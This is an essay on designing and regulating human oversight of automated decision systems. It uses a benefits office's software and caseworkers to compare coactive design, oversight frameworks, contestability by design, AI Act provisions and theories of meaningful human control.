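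An experiment could show whether studying the larger unit is useful in a particular case. Suppose an airline replaces the card and the manual bugs with a computer that sets both dials. A test of how well pilots read the dials would probably find fewer misplaced markers. Hutchins's account suggests a possible drawback, because the crew would no longer say the speeds aloud or have a card to compare with the weight display. Researchers could enter a wrong weight in a flight simulator and count how many crews notice it with each arrangement. If equal numbers did, studying the whole cockpit would have added nothing to the decision about whether to install the computer.

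### Where does the unit end?

If the speed card is part of the cockpit's memory, it is hard to see what excludes the card's printer, the airline that wrote the manual, or the people who loaded the fuel. A unit of analysis that can grow without limit explains nothing in particular, and critics can fairly call any boundary arbitrary.

But different questions call for different stopping points, and some are clearly better than others for a given question.

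| Question about the warehouse worker's refusal | What the unit has to include |
|---|---|
| Why did this caseworker agree with the software? | The caseworker, her screen and the file |
| Why do most of her colleagues miss back pay too? | Their workload, targets and training as well |
| Why does the software treat back pay as regular income? | The developers, the income rule or training data, and the employers' wage records |

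The separate human and machine depend on a chosen boundary too, as in Baum and Laux's example of the driver.

A bigger problem is that people may choose the boundary that suits them. A software company would rather have the unit end at the caseworker's desk, and an office manager might prefer it to end at the software. Researchers can try several boundaries and see whether their conclusion changes, but a law would have to fix the boundary in advance and make someone responsible for what happens inside it.

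Trist and colleagues did this in the mines. The face with 14 groups had a less efficient system for hauling coal away. It reached 67 per cent of its potential when they counted the resulting delays against it, and 78 per cent when they did not. Neither figure was obviously right. The miners were not to blame for the seam outgrowing its haulage, but the haulage was also in poor repair because managers kept moving maintenance workers to help faces that had fallen behind. The other face reached 95 per cent on both calculations, so the choice of boundary changed the size of the gap but not which face did better.

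The benefits office could report its remaining errors in the same way, both with and without those caused by unclear wage records. If it meets its target only without them, it does so by excluding cases like the warehouse worker's.

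## How is a joint human-machine system designed?

A designer who treats the caseworker, the software and the office as one joint system still has to decide what the caseworker's screen shows. Function allocation means deciding who does each task. In a joint system, the designer also has to work out who could help with each task and what the parties would need to know about each other for that help to work.

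### Who can help with each task?

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these questions into a method for building robots that work with people. It starts from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do a task competently alone. A person or robot without the necessary capacity is dependent, and interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage such gaps. Some gaps are hard, as when a robot can lift only 50 pounds and the object weighs more. Others are soft, meaning that help would improve the work but isn't required. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is giving soft support. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle this optional help.

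Adding a helper can also create new needs. A guide dog helps a blind person get around obstacles, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, an office that adds a caseworker to its software has to show her why the software recommended a refusal.

The method works roughly like this:

1. Break the work into tasks and list the capacities that each one requires.
2. Rate each possible performer as able to do the task alone, able but not fully reliable, partly able, or unable.
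3. Rate what everyone else could contribute: help that the task requires, help that makes it more reliable, help that makes it more efficient, or nothing.
4. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Build something that meets those requirements, then check whether it has disturbed the other relationships.

A robot that Fong described in 2001 illustrates the fourth step. It could avoid obstacles but needed a person to judge reliably whether it could drive through one. To help, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), rely on the robot to ask before it continues (predictability), and change what it does by answering (directability). Fong used a handheld screen to show the person a picture and a yes-or-no question. Johnson and colleagues warn against simply maximising all three, because too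 much information can be as harmful as too little.

For the benefits office, the analysis might produce the following table. The ratings are illustrative, and a real office would have to test them.

| Task | Who can do it | Who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Software, but it misreads poor scans | Caseworker, for reliability | She sees the original page beside the extracted figures | The software always marks a doubtful figure | Her correction changes the calculation |
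| Noticing missing circumstances | Caseworker, unreliably | Claimant, who knows what a payment was for; software, which can spot conflicting records | The claimant sees the income figure before any refusal | The office always asks when records conflict | Her answer holds the claim until someone has read it |
| Deciding | Caseworker | Software, which saves her the arithmetic | She sees the payslip and the rule | She knows which claims the software tends to get wrong | She can pay, refuse or hold the claim |
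| Explaining | Caseworker | Software, which keeps a record of the figures and the rule | She sees which fact decided the claim | The claimant knows who will answer and when | The claimant's question reaches that caseworker |
| Correcting | Caseworker, for one claim only | Analyst, who can change the income rule | The analyst sees each reversal and the reason for it | The caseworker knows when the rule will change | The analyst can hold similar refusals in the meantime |

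A Fitts-style list would assign the reading and arithmetic to the software and everything else to the caseworker. That division is sensible, but it leaves out the claimant, who knows about the back pay. It also makes the caseworker solely responsible for noticing missing circumstances, because software doesn't understand why an employer might pay several months' wages at once. Software can still detect that two records disagree without that understanding, which is enough to prompt a question to the claimant.

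The ratings also depend on the design. When Johnson and colleagues analysed how a remote operator and a robot could pick up a hose, they could rate the operator as able to see the hose only because they had already built her a video feed. A caseworker's ability to notice back pay depends on whether her screen shows the payslip. Fitts compared people with machines in general, whereas these ratings apply to particular people using a particular version of the system. The designer has to revise them whenever the system changes.

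### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues tried the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. The organisers limited how much data teams could send to encourage autonomous robots. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for using more data and designed its system for the robot and operator to work together.

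The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose with a script, a recorded sequence of movements that the robot played back. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script no longer let the operator check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but if one went wrong, she had to abandon the whole script. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a movement.

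In the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered every time by trying again or using another method. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but the team says it would have failed three runs without the less convenient option of moving individual joints.

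The team won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but a contest doesn't show how much of the result came from the method and how much from the team's skill. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same controls without the method. To test the method, researchers would have to give similar teams the same robot and teach only some of them coactive design.

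### Designing the overseer's job

The hose team's one operator both did the work and supervised it. In larger organisations, supervision is often a separate job with its own tools, colleagues and manager. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide the system into a task layer and an oversight layer and treat both as sociotechnical. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has the same structure, with overseers instead of users, and perhaps a warning system or an audit log. After each intervention, overseers observe how it changed the task layer. One person can have a role in both layers, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its mistakes.

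Gaube and colleagues usually split oversight further, into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns, then changes the software, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

One of their examples is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. It transcribes poor recordings badly, especially if the applicant's first language isn't English, which can lower her score. The hiring manager gets a warning about the sound quality and can ignore the score. A technician checks whether scores are drifting for whole groups of applicants and can stop the evaluation. A compliance officer judges whether the reported problems amount to unfairness. The three have to report to each other because the manager, who looks at one applicant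 at a time, would struggle to find a pattern across a group. The benefits office needs the same kind of reporting for the last row of its table. Without it, a caseworker could reverse the same back-pay error every week without the analyst knowing.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But Gaube and colleagues had invented the framework themselves, and they did not compare organisations that used it with organisations that didn't. The template also has a heading for people "affected by the AI system", but the hiring example lists only the hiring manager there. It leaves out applicants, who might immediately spot errors in their own transcripts if they could read them.

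A completed template also can't show what the overseer's job is like after several weeks. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. A researcher attended the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

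The researchers looked at whether the work was stimulating, gave a sense of mastery, left the tutors some autonomy, connected them with other people and was tolerable. Autonomy and workload were mostly fine. But the tutors found the work repetitive, didn't know whether their comments had any effect and felt cut off from the students. In week nine, the researchers made six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose conversations, for example by length. They liked the control and found the work less monotonous.
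- A shared page let them show each other interesting cases, which gave them a sense of community.
- An inbox contained feedback on their comments. They valued it but wanted it more often.
- A button saved conversations for later. One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues.
- A message function let them write to a student, who could not reply. One tutor used it to send criticism meant for the AI.
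- The researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier comments, so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

Between the workshops, the sense of mastery rose for every tutor but one. Ratings for connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though the tutors praised the shared page. The researchers suggest that sharing cases may have made the tutors notice how little contact the job still offered.

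Two problems remained that a better interface could not solve. The assistant changed only once in response to the comments, because the lecturer first wanted to know whether they were any good. This was prudent, but it left the tutors with little of the causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The tutors also lacked a common standard. One realised that he had seen a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. An interface can show tutors that they disagree, but whoever runs the course has to decide how much a hint should reveal. Similarly, redesigning the caseworker's screen cannot settle whether back pay counts as income.

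The study is small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. With six changes and no comparison group, it is hard to tell which change had which effect. The researchers studied how the work felt but did not count how many of the assistant's bad answers the tutors caught, and a change that improves one can worsen the other. For example, a tutor who uses the filter to find stimulating conversations may miss a serious error in a dull one, so an office that adopted such a filter should also assign some cases at random. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that overseers who learn from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

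### Designing for the claimant

The claimant is in the benefits table only because someone thought to include her. Johnson's team had two members, a robot and an operator, and the method would have allowed the office to list only two as well.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, starts from the person whom the decision affects. He argues that it is unclear which decisions the legal right to human intervention covers, and that even a clear right may fail in practice because people lack the information to use it or because the human who steps in is also biased. He proposes contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his "bare minimum", that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention. An article from the University of Melbourne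 emphasises his proposal that the people most likely to be affected help to design the system.

In the benefits office, this could begin before anyone writes the software. Claimants and welfare advisers would go through the planned questions, and someone who had once received back pay might ask where to enter it. Later, the office would show each claimant the income figure it was using and let her dispute it before refusing her claim. If she complained after a refusal, her complaint would go to a person who could reverse the refusal.

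Third parties matter because many people never complain. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and some because they expected no answer. *Contestable AI by Design*, a poster with a similar approach, proposes tools that let outside groups examine a system and request intervention on behalf of others. A union could then challenge the treatment of back pay for all its members, including those who had accepted their refusals.

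Researchers disagree about how much "contest" should cover. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest a decision is more than a right to human intervention or a general objection to the result. If so, an official who reopens the file and refuses again without addressing the back pay has probably not respected the claimant's right to contest. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as a means of getting decisions reversed. It distinguishes this from recourse, where the person accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a different one. The warehouse worker contests her refusal by showing that the payment covered several months. A claimant who does earn too much might seek recourse by asking when she could apply again. The narrow definition is easier to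 test, because an office can count reversals, but it leaves out disputes about the income rule itself.

Involving claimants in design could also serve the agency more than the claimants. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, one participant said the reasons for including them were to bring in their perspectives, but also to make unfavourable decisions more acceptable and to meet administrative requirements for consultation. An agency could achieve the last two without changing any rules. A list of what it changed after hearing from claimants would be a better sign of their influence.

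### What each method needs

| Method | What it requires | What it leaves out | How people have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactive design | A task analysis, ratings of every party and repeated redesign | Who belongs in the table | Its inventors used it in a robotics contest |
| Two-layer framework | Defined roles, tools and reporting routes | How many errors the arrangement should catch | Its inventors filled in templates for four cases |
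| Interface redesign | Overseers who report on their work and developers who respond | The standard for a good answer | Eight tutors used the changes for about three weeks |
| Contestability by design | Affected people involved from the start, and a way to reverse decisions | How staff and software should share the remaining work | Mainly argument and interviews |

An office could combine these methods because they overlap little. It could draw up the coactive table with claimants, then use the two-layer template to assign the analyst's part in the last row. Only coactive design comes with evidence about task performance, and that evidence is about robots. The most useful trial would be for the benefits office to ask a random half of claimants to confirm their income figure before a decision, then have experts check a sample of refusals from each half.

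### A thousand claims a day

One objection to these methods is that they suit small teams of experts with time to spare. In the hose runs, which were limited to 30 minutes, the operator intervened about once every two minutes, pausing scripts nine times and correcting them seven times on average. The thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still applies coactive design to robots that expert operators develop, debug and adapt. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) recommends coactive design for AI agents, but calls putting it into practice "a complex challenge" that requires sophisticated models of shared context and real-time coordination.

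The objection is right about the evidence, but the office only has to draw up the table once for each type of claim. It can then use the table to decide where people should spend their time. Instead of spending two minutes on each of 1,000 claims, the five caseworkers could spend 15 minutes on each of 140. Suppose the software flags 120 claims with conflicting records. The caseworkers could study those properly and use the remaining time to check 20 random claims for problems the software failed to flag. The drawback is that no one reads the other 860 decisions before they go out. If the software flags 400 claims, the caseworkers have only about five minutes per claim, and the office needs more staff or a more selective flag.

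Asking claimants about their income takes less staff time than reviewing every file, but it shifts work to people who may be ill, busy or unable to read the message. The office would still need someone to call those who don't answer, since silence doesn't confirm that a figure is right.

Speed is a harder problem. The DARPA contest delayed the connection by at least half a second, so the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. Johnson and colleagues therefore marked balance as a task with no useful human support and put a lot of effort into making the walking software reliable, rather than adding a human check. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

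A coding agent, for example, could work on a copy of the user's files and stop only before a step that it can't undo. The user would then get a few important requests instead of 100 mostly harmless ones. She would need to see what had changed, know which steps always make the agent stop, and be able to restore the old version.

Even this requires a designer to know roughly what the agent will do and how reliably. Johnson's team had nine months to prepare for three kinds of task with one simulated robot, which still fell 12 times. An instruction such as "sort out my accounts" doesn't give the designer a list of tasks to rate, and by the time the designer has worked one out, the user may have switched to a new agent with different weaknesses.

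## How could law regulate the whole arrangement?

Most oversight laws don't require anyone to test caseworkers, software and office procedures together, though a designer can. Under the AI Act, the software company and the benefits office can each meet their obligations while caseworkers still miss errors. Crootof and colleagues, who described the "MABA-MABA trap" of adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, want legislators to regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system. Legislators would first decide what they want the person to do, then consider the field's existing laws and institutions, and write rules for design, staffing and organisation.

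If legislators can't agree on the human's purpose, they can make the company that builds or uses the system declare one. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that defend their declaration well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith in court for those that refuse to make one. The maker of an automated truck would have to state whether its driver is there to correct errors, to keep a job or to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues doubt that any company would admit to the last. Still, a declaration would be a small burden and could matter after a crash. If the driver had no time to correct an error, a company that had declared this to be her purpose would have to explain why.

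### Trains, reactors and medical devices

American regulators already write rules of this kind for some dangerous equipment. Crootof and colleagues give three examples, which differ mainly in how much detail the regulator supplies.

| | Railroads | Nuclear reactors | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Detailed rules for displays, controls and warnings | A control room that reflects current research on human performance | An interface that the intended users can operate |
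| Staffing | Training and limits on fatigue | Operator training | Training as one way to reduce risk |
| Organisation | Hazard logs and plans to manage fatigue | Emergency procedures and crisis management | Attention to where people will use the device |
| Where the detail is | In the regulations | In separate guidelines | In general guidance |

The railroad rules cover systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They must keep her "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her early enough to act, and tell her what the automation has done and why. They must also put urgent information in the centre of her view and less urgent information in the lower right corner, and use no more than seven colours.

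Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance in a form that can be compared with later experience. This rule would help the benefits office. If the software company had assumed that caseworkers would catch 80 of 100 errors, and the office's records showed they caught 20, someone would have to explain the difference.

The nuclear regulator tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, in which an instrument wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed. Certain applicants to build a reactor must now submit their control room design for approval, along with a programme for improving procedures and training. The regulations are brief, but the accompanying guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations run to 563 pages.

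Manufacturers of some medical devices, such as chest compression machines, must test whether the intended users can operate the device effectively with its design and labels. In its guidance, the regulator asks manufacturers to consider dim light, noise, and rooms that contain several models of the same device. The guidance doesn't specify how many colours to use, because medical devices and their users vary more than trains and their drivers do.

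Crootof and colleagues call these examples successful but give no accident figures. The examples therefore show that such rules are possible, not how much harm they prevent. All three come from fields where failures can kill and an expert agency has the power to intervene. Crootof and colleagues accept that such costly regulation may be harder to justify in other fields.

A wrongly refused benefits claim is harder to notice than a train crash, because it looks like a correct refusal until somebody opens the file. A benefits regulator would therefore have to look for errors. Engineers also like to give machines a safe way to fail, such as having a drone return home when it loses contact. A benefits system has no equally simple option, because stopping it leaves claimants without money. The law might have to require the office to pay people provisionally while the software is down.

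Organisations can undo good design and training. Crootof and colleagues therefore want rules that keep people out of double binds, in which they must choose between goals their employer has made hard to reconcile. An inspector looking for a double bind in the benefits office would have to examine managers' targets and perhaps interview caseworkers. Both take longer than inspecting a screen, and a caseworker may be reluctant to criticise her manager.

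### A person who checks faces

Crootof and colleagues illustrate their approach with an imagined regulator who wants a person to check the police's face-recognition matches to prevent false arrests. The checker's main job would be to correct errors, including the software's more frequent errors for women and people of colour. They don't claim human review is the best way to regulate the technology.

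The regulator would then have to consider problems the checker can't fix. If people mainly object that the police watch Black neighbourhoods too closely, more accurate matches won't address the objection, and adding a checker could amount to "ethics washing". The ordinary constitutional rules on searches and fair procedure still apply.

A regulator who went ahead would let the police buy only software that met a minimum standard of accuracy and whose maker had tested whether people could successfully correct its errors. The rules might set the checkers' training, specify whether they are police employees or outside contractors, and protect their jobs if they report problems. Checkers would also need a way to review the system's overall performance, with tests or audits before and during use.

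The AI Act's two-person check sets how many people must confirm a match, whereas these rules would also cover how well they do it. But Crootof and colleagues don't suggest a minimum accuracy or say what share of false matches a checker should catch. Without such numbers, a police force could satisfy the rules with a short course and an annual report. Choosing between employees and contractors is also hard, because a contractor doesn't answer to the arresting officer's superiors but may want the police to renew her contract.

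### Proof before use

Green proposes that governments settle such questions before they use a system, an approach he calls institutional oversight. His review of 41 official texts on oversight found little evidence for what they prescribe. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human supervision works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

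This shifts the burden from the caseworker to the people who chose the software and set her workload. Green thinks a promise of human oversight now lets agencies promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its influence when criticized. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion that staff would review.

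Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning with each score and relied on the judge's discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the score makes no difference, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. A judge might still value a score that supports her own view, but only if she has reason to trust it.

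Green's rule would require the benefits office to run a trial with real caseworkers, their usual screens and two minutes per claim. If 80 of 100 errors got through, the office could not present the caseworkers as a safeguard. It would have to change the arrangement and test it again, or not use the software.

A trial has weaknesses too. Caseworkers may read more carefully when they know they are being studied, and the result may no longer hold after the next software update. Repeating the trial for every small change would be expensive, so the law would have to define which changes are large enough to require a new one. A strict rule could also keep a bad process in place. If caseworkers without software wrongly decide 150 of 1,000 claims and take six weeks over them, rejecting software that leaves 80 errors would hurt claimants. The agency should therefore also have to report results for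 its existing process.

The AI Act requires something similar but weaker. Under the 2024 wording of Article 27, public bodies must assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them, and report the results to the authorities. The assessment must describe how the body will carry out human oversight. The benefits office would have to say who will check the claims, but Article 27 doesn't expressly require it to show that the checking works.

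### Seven principles and seven colours

Jones wants rules broad enough for any kind of automation, from credit scoring to self-driving cars. She proposes seven principles:

- Assess the risks to the people who operate the system and to those it affects.
- Make the system understandable to the people who work with it.
- Make sure that failures are noticeable and that people can correct them.
- Test for discrimination, and test with a diverse range of users.
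- Take account of sensitive situations and of people's preferences about their information.
- Compare what happens to people and social values when tasks move between human and machine.
- Keep a list of what the system can and can't be expected to do, and update it.

The comparison of tasks is her most distinctive principle, because it applies whether a person is joining or leaving the process. It also requires designers to consider the harm of not automating. An office that switched from reading every claim to reading only those with conflicting records would have to compare its errors before and after the change. Jones complains that European data protection law doesn't ask whether adding a person makes errors more or less likely.

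Other principles would be hard to enforce. An inspector would struggle, for example, to show that an office had failed to take account of a sensitive situation. Jones wants the questions to be hard enough that designers have to work out the answers with users, lawyers and policymakers. Her model is a set of 1970s principles on personal data, which lawmakers have built into nearly every information privacy law. She admits that her own list is probably incomplete and certainly underdeveloped.

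The railroad limit of seven colours has the opposite fault. An inspector can check it in a minute, but a screen with six colours may still hide the payslip. The medical device rule is a good compromise for software that changes quickly, because it leaves the design to the manufacturer but requires the manufacturer to show that the intended users can work with it. A similar rule for benefits software would also need to specify the workload, because a caseworker who can use the screen well with ten minutes per case may not manage with two.

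### How far do the European rules already go?

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of Article 14 to technical standards. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies have drafted a standard that includes human oversight.

The presumption covers requirements for the system, such as Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A standard can therefore specify how the software company should design and test the caseworkers' screen, but following it won't prove that the benefits office has enough caseworkers. The 2024 Act similarly requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but not on Article 26, though the Commission may choose to do so.

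Some provisions do connect the two sides. When providers reduce risks, they must consider the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer, and the setting where people will probably use the system. They must also monitor how the system performs after they sell it, which can include collecting data from deployers. A standard could build on these duties by requiring providers to test the system with typical caseworkers and to state in the instructions how much time each claim needs. Article 26 would then require the office to follow those instructions.

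The Commission's draft guidelines on classification call for assessing connected software modules together, but not for assessing the software together with the caseworkers. The EDPS pays more attention to managers, workloads and incentives, but its paper on oversight is advice and doesn't bind the benefits office. Europe so far has parts of a system-level approach, but no general duty to measure the combined results of the people and software.

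Enforcement is also lighter than in the nuclear example. A company that makes benefits software normally assesses its own compliance with the AI Act, whereas the nuclear regulator can refuse a permit. Crootof and colleagues feared that self-assessment under the 2021 draft would let the industry shape the rules to suit itself. Prior approval reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since a regulator may depend on the companies it regulates for expertise.

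### Would new concepts change a rule?

In their Verfassungsblog essay, Schwemer and Koivisto propose first exploring whether the EU could consolidate its scattered provisions and define "oversight", "intervention" and "review" once for the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. Sector-specific laws could then use the same definitions.

They don't draft the definitions, but one would help with the Digital Services Act, for example, which only requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on complaints. If a common definition of review required a person to examine the individual case and have the power to change the result, a platform could no longer argue that skimming 500 drafted answers was enough. Small companies could also learn one set of terms instead of paying lawyers to compare three.

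A definition can also do harm if it ignores the differences between these laws. Intervention under the GDPR serves one person, while oversight under the AI Act reduces risks for everyone. If legislators chose the weakest common meaning to satisfy all sides, claimants could lose protection. Schwemer and Koivisto point out that the EU could clarify its terms without first deciding whether, when and how humans should be involved. That makes clarification more feasible, but it also means clear terms alone would not give the caseworker more than two minutes.

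Koivisto's own, more radical proposal is to treat both officials and software as legal technology, meaning a formalised process for creating a legal product, such as an administrative decision. Software follows its code, while an official follows statutes and office routines and is trained to set her own sympathies aside. Koivisto concludes that the "pure" human whom oversight laws rely on to control technology is a legal fiction.

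This description draws attention to an imbalance in the GDPR, which gives people a right against solely automated decisions but no matching right against solely human ones, although officials also get tired and have prejudices. Koivisto does not propose a new provision, but one that fitted her idea might require the benefits office to audit refusals in the same way whether a caseworker or the software made them. These audits would provide the comparison that Green's rule needs, but they would add the work of auditing caseworkers.

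An office might start managing caseworkers by their error rates alone, as if they were software. Koivisto asks whether we can reduce people to cogs in a machine without serious ethical problems, and leaves the question open. A legislator could reduce this risk by using the audit to judge the office's process and forbidding managers to use it to discipline individual caseworkers.

Krištofík wants to change the philosophical foundation of the AI Act. He combines the critical posthumanism of Rosi Braidotti with the information ethics of Luciano Floridi, which gives inherent value to everything that exists as part of a shared world of information. Krištofík calls the result "ontocentric", because it puts being in general, rather than humans, at the centre. Floridi was a member of the expert group that advised the EU on "human-centric" AI, yet he called that idea "anachronistic" and "trivially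 true".

An ontocentric Article 14 would treat oversight as the continuous work of a network of people and systems, rather than one person's control over a machine. Krištofík mentions three ways to achieve this: transparency duties for developers, continuous monitoring, and helping everyone involved in using the system understand it. He would also have authorities track how AI affects society and the environment, and give a voice to people the law now overlooks.

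These are reasonable measures, but they don't depend on the philosophy. The AI Act already contains duties on transparency and monitoring, and Crootof and colleagues reach similar recommendations from ordinary engineering. Krištofík also exaggerates the difference from current law when he says the Act requires "absolute oversight", since Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each output.

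Krištofík's proposal is vaguest about enforcement. He wants new institutions that work less hierarchically but doesn't describe their powers. He cites research which found that accountability improved when courts fully integrated AI into their work instead of treating it as an outside tool. But a network can't pay a fine or reopen a file, so even if the software company, the office and the analyst share responsibility for the warehouse worker's refusal, the law still has to name which of them must answer her letter. He also hopes that less rigid oversight will encourage innovation, and a company could use that argument to ask for fewer checks without offering anything in return.

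### What an inspector would ask for

The proposals look quite different to someone who has to enforce them. The table's entries on inspection spell out some of what the proposals leave implicit.

| Proposal | What an inspector would examine | Consequence of failing | Main practical objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| System regulation (Crootof and colleagues) | Test results, screens, training, workloads and targets | Refusal of a licence, or fines | High cost, and organisations are hard to audit |
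| Institutional oversight (Green) | A trial of staff and software together | The agency may not use the system | Repeated trials, and results that may not last |
| Seven principles (Jones) | Records of how designers considered each principle | Depends on the law that adopts them | Vague duties |
| Common vocabulary (Schwemer and Koivisto) | Whether the person's role fits the definition | The existing penalties of each law | Clear terms don't ensure good results |
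| Legal technology (Koivisto) | Human and automated decisions by the same tests | Not specified | Offices might treat staff as components |
| Ontocentric oversight (Krištofík) | Transparency and monitoring across the network | Not specified | Nobody in particular may be responsible |

The cost depends heavily on how the regulator enforces the law. Suppose the regulator wants to know what share of a benefits office's decisions are still wrong after caseworkers review them. Experts reopen a random sample of 400 decisions and find 32 errors, or 8 per cent. The standard margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 5 and 11 per cent. If each file takes 15 minutes, the audit takes 100 hours.

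One hundred hours is about three days of normal checking for an office that handles 1,000 claims a day at two minutes each. A small office with 20 claims a day would need nearly as large a sample for the same precision, because precision depends mostly on the size of the sample, not the total number of claims. The same 100 hours would equal 150 days of its normal checking. Similarly, a large software company can spread the cost of a trial over hundreds of customers, while a new rival may have only three.

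The regulator could reduce this advantage by accepting a wider margin for small offices or letting them pool their samples. Twenty small offices that used the same software could contribute 20 files each. The pooled result would show how well the software and caseworkers do on average, but it could hide one office where each caseworker has far too many claims. Each office would therefore also have to report how long its caseworkers spend on a claim and how often they overrule the software, which it could easily take from its own records.

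## What reasons remain for keeping a separate human?

A regulator can learn from an audit that 8 per cent of an office's decisions are wrong, but the warehouse worker still wants somebody to answer for the decision in her case. Koulu finds wide agreement among legal scholars that humans should stay in control of automation. Some give practical reasons, such as that someone must be responsible for liability law to work. Others treat human involvement as indispensable in itself, usually without much explanation. The best arguments concern responsibility, individual justice, legitimacy and independence, and they support giving the human quite different jobs.

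### Responsibility

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. An autonomous weapon might create one by killing civilians in a way that neither its programmers nor its commander expected. Many people in the weapons debate want to prevent such gaps by requiring "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers long lacked a detailed theory of what that meant.

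Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer one reason. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control much. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for everyday actions. The theory requires that the process by which a person decides respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone outside needs his help fails to respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

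Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to decisions people make with the help of machines. Under their tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts relevant to them. To test this, we have to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

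The benefits software would have to pass a similar test:

- If a payment is regular monthly income, the software counts it as regular income.
- If the payment were not regular income, the software would not count it as such.

It passes the first part and fails the second, because it would treat the warehouse worker's payment as regular income either way. The office might never notice as long as few claimants received back pay.

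Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps design or use the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap. The benefits office would have the same gap if the developers knew their software couldn't recognise back pay but relied on the caseworkers to catch it. The caseworkers, meanwhile, would expect to answer for refusals but believe the software had dealt with back pay.

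This account already treats the system as a whole in most respects. The system includes the operators, their screens, and the social and legal rules around them. Designers can also improve control by changing the system's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. The reasons the system tracks may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the operator's.

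Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account still keeps part of the divide, because only human reasons count and the outcome has to be traceable to a human being. Humans and machines can form one system without being equals in it, and the account doesn't need to assume that their contributions can be added together. Suchman similarly insists that people put these arrangements together in a way that machines do not.

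Their argument therefore supports keeping a responsible human much more strongly than it supports having one review every claim, since the person who meets the tracing condition could be a developer or the office manager. The condition is also rather easy to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect such a person to be able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, but their definition mentions only understanding. An engineer at the software company could satisfy it without being able to get the refusal reversed. Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls it in their sense, and so would an office that chose its software to refuse as many people as possible.

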